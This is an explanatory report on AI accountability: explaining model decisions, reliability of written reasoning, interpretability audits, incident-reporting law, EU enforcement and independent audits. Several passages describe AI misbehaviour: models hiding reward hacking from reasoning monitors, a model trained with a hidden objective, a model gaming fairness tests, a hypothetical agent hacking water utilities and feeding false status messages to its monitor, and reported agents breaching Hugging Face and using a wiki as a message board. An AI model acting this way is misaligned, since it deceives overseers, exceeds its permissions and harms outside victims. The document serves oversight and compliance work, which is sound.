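A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change that would have altered the result. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5 and passed. An income of €55,000 would also have been enough.

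The lender can now write, "We refused your application because you missed two payments and earn €40,000. You would have passed with one missed payment, or with an income of €55,000." This is close to what the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and most people would find it more useful than the formula alone. It also shows the applicant that the refusal was wrong if one of the missed payments was the bank's error, which gives them grounds to contest it.

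Even here, the main reason depends on the comparison group. The US commentary lets lenders compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed earned €55,000 on average and had missed two payments. The contributions are then −3 for income and 0 for missed payments, so income becomes the main reason for the same refusal. Both calculations are correct, so a lender should choose its comparison group before it sees any complaints and tell the applicant which group it used.

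### Why these methods can mislead for large models

In the lender's formula, a missed payment always lowers the score by three points, but in a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others. Suppose a hiring model deducts ten points from anyone who has both a gap in employment and no degree, but nothing for either alone. A common method, the Shapley value, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, and assigns −5 to the gap and −5 to the missing degree. Explaining the gap would restore all ten points, though an applicant would reasonably conclude from these values that it could restore only five.

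Language models add the problem of deciding what counts as an input. Software can delete one word of an application at a time and measure how the score changes, but this produces broken sentences that no applicant would write. How the model scores a broken sentence may have little to do with how it scores the original. A model can also give different scores to the same text, so a single change in the ranking might be due to chance.

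A different problem with counterfactuals is that there are usually too many. A search might find that replacing "managed" with "led" in a CV moves the applicant up ten places. An auditor would want to know this because it suggests the ranking is arbitrary, but it is a poor explanation to send to the applicant. The company could also choose a harmless counterfactual, such as an extra year of experience, and leave out that a younger applicant with the same CV would have passed. Someone outside the company should therefore pick which changes to test.

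Explanation software sends a model many slightly altered inputs. A dishonest developer could build a model that recognises these inputs and behaves fairly only during the test. Testing with realistic applications, sent through the same route that customers use, makes this harder.

For important decisions, a simpler design may be worth some loss of accuracy. The language model could extract facts from the application, such as years of experience and qualifications, and a short formula could turn them into a score. The applicant could see and correct the extracted facts. The extraction might still be biased, but it would be much easier to check than a score the model produces directly.

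### Whether written reasoning can serve as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an employer pastes this text into a rejection letter, it meets the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* only if it describes what the system did. The text can read like an explanation and mention details of the applicant's CV without doing that.

A model's explanation of its output may often not match how it computed that output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path in the network approximated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

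A model's written reasoning can still help catch misconduct. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task or grading instead of doing the work. A weaker model that read the first model's reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than monitoring only actions and outputs. OpenAI also tried penalising reasoning that revealed cheating during training. A little of this helped, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

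Google had a similar experience by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong:

| Measure | Change during training |
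|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

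This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But when Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a similar run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

Developers can also damage the reasoning without penalising its content. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions a 2026 experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a common training penalty made open models' written reasoning unfaithful. The penalty keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the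 test did not yet exist.

A developer should therefore record every reward and penalty that could have affected the reasoning, even indirectly. An auditor can then check whether the tool's reasoning matches its behaviour. Suppose the auditor takes 200 applications and changes only the dates that reveal the applicant's age. The recommendation changes in 30 cases, but the reasoning mentions age in only 3 of them. The auditor should also run the original applications twice, to see how often the recommendation changes by chance. If it changes in only 2 of the 200, age probably affected most of the 30 cases, and the reasoning omitted it in nearly all of them.

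An employer can use written reasoning as a lead when investigating a complaint, but should not send it to an applicant as the explanation unless tests like this support it.

### What interpretability can offer an auditor

AI researchers usually use "interpretability" to mean the study of a network's internal calculations, which is different from NIST's meaning. This study could in principle reveal a reason for a decision that doesn't appear in the model's written output. In the hiring example, an auditor with access to the weights could look for the internal pattern that represents an applicant's age, suppress it, and see whether the rankings change.

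A change would be good evidence that age mattered, unless suppressing the pattern also disrupted something else. If nothing changed, the auditor would learn less, because the network might represent age in several places. The methods also often fail to produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describes the most relevant trial for auditors. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. An auditor who is only allowed to query a hiring tool has the same limited access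 as the fourth team. The successful teams used interpretability, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model in unusual ways, so the trial supports broad access more strongly than any single technique.

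## Reporting incidents and answering regulators

Investigators can use a good log to work out what went wrong, but someone first has to tell them about the incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's reporting requirement has since taken effect, and New York's and Illinois's will follow in January 2027. The main argument for these laws, which the Institute for Law & AI makes, is that companies know far more than governments about AI and its risks, and might not disclose serious failures unless required to.

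### What counts as an incident

The three US states require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which they define in similar terms. California's SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
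4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The first three kinds require actual harm. If a model broke into a hundred companies and copied their files without hurting anyone or causing $1 billion in damage, the incident might fall outside all four.

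The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The last category could include a hiring tool that illegally rejects older applicants, which no American frontier law would cover. According to DLA Piper, the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

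| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement or a public safety agency | 24 hours |
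| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |

The state deadlines come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). For models with systemic risk, the EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking.

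Article 73 will apply to the toolmaker in the hiring example once the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting deadline runs from when the provider knows of a possible serious incident and finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may file an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The aims listed in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) include an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns across many reports.

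### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose the company in the example has released its model and also uses it internally as an agent that maintains servers. In March 2027, the agent breaks into the networks of two water utilities, one in Illinois and one in Germany, and sends false status messages to the company's monitoring system to hide the break-ins.

| When | What the company learns | Which clock starts | Deadline |
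|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | A server is sending unusual traffic | None | None |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | The agent broke into both utilities and deceived the monitoring system | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Saturday 6 March, 10:00 |
| | | EU code, 5 days | Monday 8 March |
| | | California, 15 days | Thursday 18 March |
| Thursday 4 March, 16:00 | The agent changed the Illinois utility's chlorine settings, and people could be poisoned | All three states, 24 hours | Friday 5 March, 16:00 |

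The last reporting deadline to start expires before the others. By Friday afternoon the company needs to know which utility is in danger and whether the agent still has access. In practice, it should phone the authorities within minutes, without waiting to understand why the agent did this.

California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company can write one report with this information by Saturday morning and use it for all three states. The AI Office expects more by Monday, including the harm, the people affected, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and the company's response. The company can send its analysis of causes later. Signatories to the code must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving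 it.

Two judgements could change the deadlines in the table. If the German utility has suffered a serious and irreversible disruption, the EU deadline shortens from five days to two, so the report would be due on Friday. The company's lawyers might also argue on Wednesday that the state reporting periods had not started, because the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. That argument would be hard to sustain after Thursday's news.

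Slow investigation also postpones the reporting deadlines. The company took 49 hours to connect Monday's traffic to its agent, and the reporting periods began only then. If it had taken three weeks, they would have begun after three weeks. An auditor can look for such delays by comparing when the first alert arrived, when someone opened the logs, and when someone reached a conclusion.

### The Hugging Face breach

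The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models tested these rules. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and said it had informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had set them. According to KQED, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with a stronger model it had not yet released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

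OpenAI also told the AI Office, as the AI Act requires for serious incidents. In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the Digital SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the breach came from the company responsible for it. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. In Anthropic's case, a model gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

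The regulator therefore received the confidential report, but the public still depended on the two companies involved for information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Alliance, which represents small technology firms, also criticised Europe's "silence". A regulator that receives such a report could warn other possible victims without naming the developer.

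California received no mandatory report. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for one. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger any of the three state laws. Without deaths, injuries or enormous damage, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply, and it has an exception for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI could argue that its models were taking part in a test, but a test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to do that, so the exception might not apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state for stricter rules.

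### Whether EU law reaches a test that escapes

EU law has a different gap. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree about what happens when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and attacks a real system.

OpenAI says an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on the market in Europe, and Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to deal with risks from its development as well as its use. This is the AI Office's best argument that OpenAI had to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident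 Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If every model in the test had been unreleased, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting it.

Later disclosures raised doubts about what OpenAI considers a serious incident. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

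In another incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, while The Next Web, citing the Commission, wrote that it had. Outside researchers discovered this incident too, and a reporting duty cannot help with incidents that the developer's own monitoring misses.

OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. This is only partly convincing in the EU, where the Commission had published a template for reporting serious incidents in November 2025, but the template does not settle how severe an incident must be to qualify. In mid-September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting unintended model behaviour faster.

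### The AI Office's powers

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the AI Act's reporting duty was in force but the AI Office could not yet punish a company for ignoring it. That changed on 2 August 2026. Four articles of the Act set out what the Office can now do:

| Article | Power | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Office states its legal basis and purpose and sets a deadline |
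| 92 | Evaluate a model | The Office, or experts it appoints, can test the model and get access to it, including its source code |
| 93 | Require action | The provider may have to comply with a duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. One with €300 million could face €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, notes that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request. It can also fine one that gives incorrect or misleading answers, so a careless reply may lead to a fine even if the model itself complies.

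The Office does not have to use these powers in order, but Wilson Sonsini reports that it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange about how a provider meets its duties. If that doesn't resolve its concerns, the Office turns to its formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI, but the Commission has not yet announced a fine or a recall under them.

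### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, reportedly to more than 30 providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

In its requests, the Commission asked many questions about copyright. It also asked about safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, who represents providers, says companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the safety topics were security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

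The Commission took a harder tone as more incidents came to light. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the hacking incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found these insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what the Commission wanted to know:

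- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

A company can answer the first question only if it has searched its logs for similar behaviour. If it investigated only the incident in the news, it would have to guess, admit it doesn't know, or start searching after the response period has begun.

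The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory would directly test the research exemption, and a court may eventually have to decide whether the theory is right.

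### A small office with many providers

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures in July, saying that the Office had 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Virkkunen has told the European Parliament that the safety unit has over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

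If 36 people had to examine 30 providers, there would be little more than one full-time person per provider. The same people also handle incident reports and read the long reports providers submit for each systemic-risk model. One thorough evaluation of a frontier model could occupy several specialists for weeks. The Office can probably check whether answers are complete and consistent, but it cannot independently test most of what companies tell it.

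Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This makes sense for catastrophic risk, but it would leave little time for copyright complaints, most of which concern ordinary data collection rather than dangerous capabilities. The Office can hire outside experts for evaluations, which would help if it can find experts who do not also work for the companies.

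The Future Society and other groups argue in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing use and test results. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and its first two known leads on unreported OpenAI incidents came from independent researchers.

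### What a company should have ready

Each duty needs one named owner and a deputy, because a 72-hour reporting period can include a weekend. In the water utility example, the person on call at 16:00 on Thursday must be able to alert the authorities without first finding a lawyer. The company should separately name someone to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and that person should not head the team whose model caused it.

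If the owner decides not to report an incident, they should record their reasons and the facts available at the time. A regulator may still disagree, but the decision will be easier to defend than one with no recorded reasons. Companies have less reason to hesitate about reporting in the EU, because the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

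The evidence file should contain the model's documentation, safety reports, test results and logs, along with the hash of each released version. A company can test the file with a drill in which someone from another department picks a model released six months ago and asks how many times it has tried to get around a restriction, which version did so, and who reviewed each case. The time it takes to answer shows whether the company could meet a request's deadline, which might be two weeks.

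Answers to different regulators need to agree. Suppose the company tells Illinois that its agent first entered the utilities' networks on Sunday night, then tells the AI Office that it happened on Monday morning. The two times may differ only because of time zones, but one of the regulators will want an explanation. The company should keep a single timeline in one time zone, mark what it knows, what it suspects and what it has not checked, and write every report from that timeline. If a fact changes, the company should correct every report that contains it.

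A developer's reports to different regulators need to describe the same facts, even when the reports are confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but according to the text in Counsel Stack, officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The reports can still legitimately reach different conclusions, because an event may be a serious incident in the EU and fall below California's threshold, as the Hugging Face breach apparently did.

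Staff have to start preserving records before anyone knows whether there will be an inquiry. In the first hours, engineers will want to stop the agent and rebuild the servers, which can destroy the evidence of how it got out. They should first cut off the agent's access, then copy the disks, logs and memory, and only then rebuild. The legal team should have the authority to suspend automatic deletion of logs, checkpoints and staff messages the same day, and should record anything that has already been lost. It should limit the suspension to relevant material, since data protection law still applies to the rest.

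The order must extend to cloud hosts and other suppliers, which may delete their own records on schedule. Business customers have a similar problem when the incident happens at the supplier. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* discusses a May 2026 attack that put malicious code into widely used software packages and reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had taken customer data. An employer that depends on such a supplier should save each notice it receives, the time it arrived, the model version in use that day, and its reasons for continuing or stopping.

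## Preparing for an independent audit

An independent auditor checks every year, even if nothing has gone wrong, whether a developer has met the law and kept its own published commitments. From January 2028, Illinois will be the first US state to require a yearly audit of every large frontier developer. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

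### Illinois's yearly audit

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Safety frameworks also become compulsory in Illinois on 1 January 2028, so a developer that has just written its first one will have little for an auditor to examine. The act sets no time limit for an audit, and the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

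Auditors do not need a licence, but they must show that they are competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore win the work and hire the engineers it lacks. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing that does not yet have an agreed meaning for AI.

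Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest. It plainly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it's less clear whether it rules out a firm that earns ten times its audit fee by advising the same developer on tax. A developer can also keep the same auditor indefinitely.

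The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit the notes and copies the auditor makes. Since this requirement mentions only "materials", a developer might refuse to let the auditor interview staff or run the model. The auditor could reply that the act requires it to assess the developer's internal controls, and that it can't do so without talking to the people who operate them.

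The auditor's report must contain:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit
5. how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have
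6. the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The act's text, from the Illinois General Assembly, requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act, but the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor can still examine how the company handles incidents, because the framework must cover that, but the clause doesn't require the auditor to check that the company reported each one within 72 hours.

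Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

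A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that publishes no transparency report. A bad audit result carries no penalty itself, but it may reveal a violation that does, such as a broken commitment in the framework. The developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

Cooley warns that audit reports may show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the process. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. A trial in 2027 would give a company time to fix missing records, but a written list of known problems could be used against the company if it ignored them.

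### New York, California and the EU

New York's original RAISE Act and an early version of California's SB 53 also required independent audits, but both states dropped them.

The Illinois report will probably matter in California and New York anyway, because a developer is likely to publish one framework for all three states. If the auditor finds that the company broke a promise in that framework, the finding is also evidence for the attorneys general of the other two states.

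The EU regulates high-risk systems more closely than any US state, yet it lets many providers assess their own systems. Before selling its ranking tool, the toolmaker must complete a conformity assessment. For hiring, credit and most other listed uses, Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider do this alone. The provider compares its quality management system and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. An outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

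Self-assessment is cheap, and the toolmaker knows its product best. But the tool may start ranking applicants before anyone outside the company has read the file, unless a national authority asks for it. Vietnam's AI law is stricter. According to Cooley, it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

The EU's code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, whereas an Illinois auditor has to examine the company.

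### Registering and licensing auditors

Illinois leaves each developer to judge whether its auditor is qualified, while California and Virginia have started by focusing on the auditors themselves. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the measures their lawmakers enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California bills.

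California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Its companion, SB 813, asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards for bodies that check AI developers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such bodies. The coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

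A registry lets the public see who conducts audits and lets the state remove auditors from the list. Registration will be little evidence of an auditor's quality until the SB 813 groups agree on what counts as good work. Several frontier developers are based in California, so an auditor who works at their offices on an Illinois audit will probably need to register in California.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

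A bill in Congress would set up a federal system of audits and licensed verifiers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the biggest developers into two tiers. A developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to be in either tier.

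| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development in the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit and continuing assessment |
| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer followed its framework | Also whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
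| Who does the work | A competent third party with no financial interest | For the assessment, an IVO with a federal licence |

A laboratory that has earned $60 million in three years and spent $1.2 billion would count as large under this bill, but not in Illinois, where the threshold is $500 million a year.

The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois clause, but the bill gives the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials, which settles whether the auditor can interview staff. For very large developers, the IVO must also assess whether the developer achieves an acceptable level of protection, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is very hard to judge because nobody knows how to tell a one in 10,000 chance of an incident from a one in 100 chance. If the incident would kill 1,000 people, the expected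 toll is 0.1 deaths at the lower probability, which almost any medical benefit would outweigh, and 10 deaths at the higher one.

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings before the government saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether they were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

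An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to act. It would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity might attract firms that would otherwise stay out for fear that one mistake could bankrupt them, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

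Several parts of the scheme depend on institutions that don't exist yet. Very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that official would have 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that only one line in the definitions creates the office.

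OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit provision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

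### One audit from scope to remedy

Suppose the company in the example hires an auditor to examine its conduct during 2028. As described earlier, the company promised in its framework that if a model completes half of a fixed set of 100 hacking tasks, only vetted customers may use its strongest cyber features. The company's latest model completed 58 of the tasks.

The company and the auditor first agree on the scope, meaning the period, the models and the parts of the company that the audit covers. The company might prefer to leave out models that only its own staff use, but the framework has to address those too. The published report should list anything left out of the audit, because readers will otherwise assume that the auditor examined it.

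The auditor then turns each promise into a criterion that the company can pass or fail. The framework uses the word "vetted" without defining it, so the auditor talks to the company and then writes down a definition. A customer counts as vetted if, before it first used the features, staff confirmed its identity, it signed the terms of use, and a named reviewer approved it. If a passage has two plausible readings, the company must choose one in writing before the auditor opens the records.

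A manager's assurance that everyone follows the procedure is weak evidence. A dated approval is stronger, especially if an outsider holds its hash. The strongest evidence is what the auditor produces itself, for example by hashing the weights on the servers that customers reach, or by choosing 20 of the hacking tasks and rerunning them.

Interviews can fill gaps in the records. The auditor could ask three engineers, separately, who had the power to stop the release and whether anyone had tried to. If each names a different person, it is unclear within the company who holds that power, a problem its documents might not show.

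A company can prepare for an audit by going through its framework line by line and noting, for each promise, which record would prove it and who keeps that record. If no such record exists, the company can start keeping one or amend the promise. It should do this before the audit period begins.

### How many records to check

The company approved 20,000 customers for the cyber features during the year, and the auditor can't read every file. If the auditor picks files at random, how many does it need to read?

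Suppose 1% of the approvals broke the rules. The chance that one random file is fine is 0.99, and the chance that n files are all fine is 0.99^n. The auditor wants at least a 95% chance of seeing one failure, so the chance of seeing none must be 5% or less:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 files. If only 0.1% of approvals broke the rules, the same sum gives

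n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

or 2,995 files. A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much work to find. At ten minutes a file, 299 files take about 50 hours, and 2,995 take one person more than twelve weeks.

If all 299 sampled files are in order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With 20,000 approvals, that still allows for almost 200 bad ones. Sampling is also unlikely to find a single disastrous mistake. If the company's only wrong approval was of a criminal group, a sample of 299 has a 1.5% chance of including it. The auditor should add a targeted search, for instance of customers whose accounts the company later suspended, and should check every item in small groups such as the year's model releases.

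The calculation works only if the auditor samples at random from a complete list. Suppose the usage logs show 20,140 customers using the cyber features, but the company has only 20,000 approvals on file. The 140 customers without an approval would matter more than anything in a sample drawn from those approvals.

In this audit, four of the 299 customers got access before a reviewer had approved them. The failure rate is 1.3% in the sample and probably between 0.4% and 3.4% overall, or roughly 80 to 680 customers. The auditor finds that all four signed up on weekends, when the software let customers in if no reviewer answered within an hour. The auditor can now search the whole list for customers who signed up on weekends instead of estimating from the sample.

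The finding in the report should state the criterion, the evidence, the cause and the likely extent. The auditor must also decide whether the deviation is "material", which the Illinois act does not define. Giving a few hundred unvetted users access to a hacking tool probably qualifies, even though the company handled almost 99% of the sampled cases correctly. To fix the problem, the company could change the software so that it refuses access when no reviewer answers, vet everyone it let in without a review, and check what they did with the tool. A second sample three months later would show whether the change worked. Illinois requires none of these steps, so the company and the auditor should agree on the second sample in their contract.

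### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only send the model questions and read its answers, can easily miss failures and often can't explain those they find. It recommends also giving auditors access to the model's internals and to "outside-the-box" information, such as development methods, documentation, data and the company's own test results.

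| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
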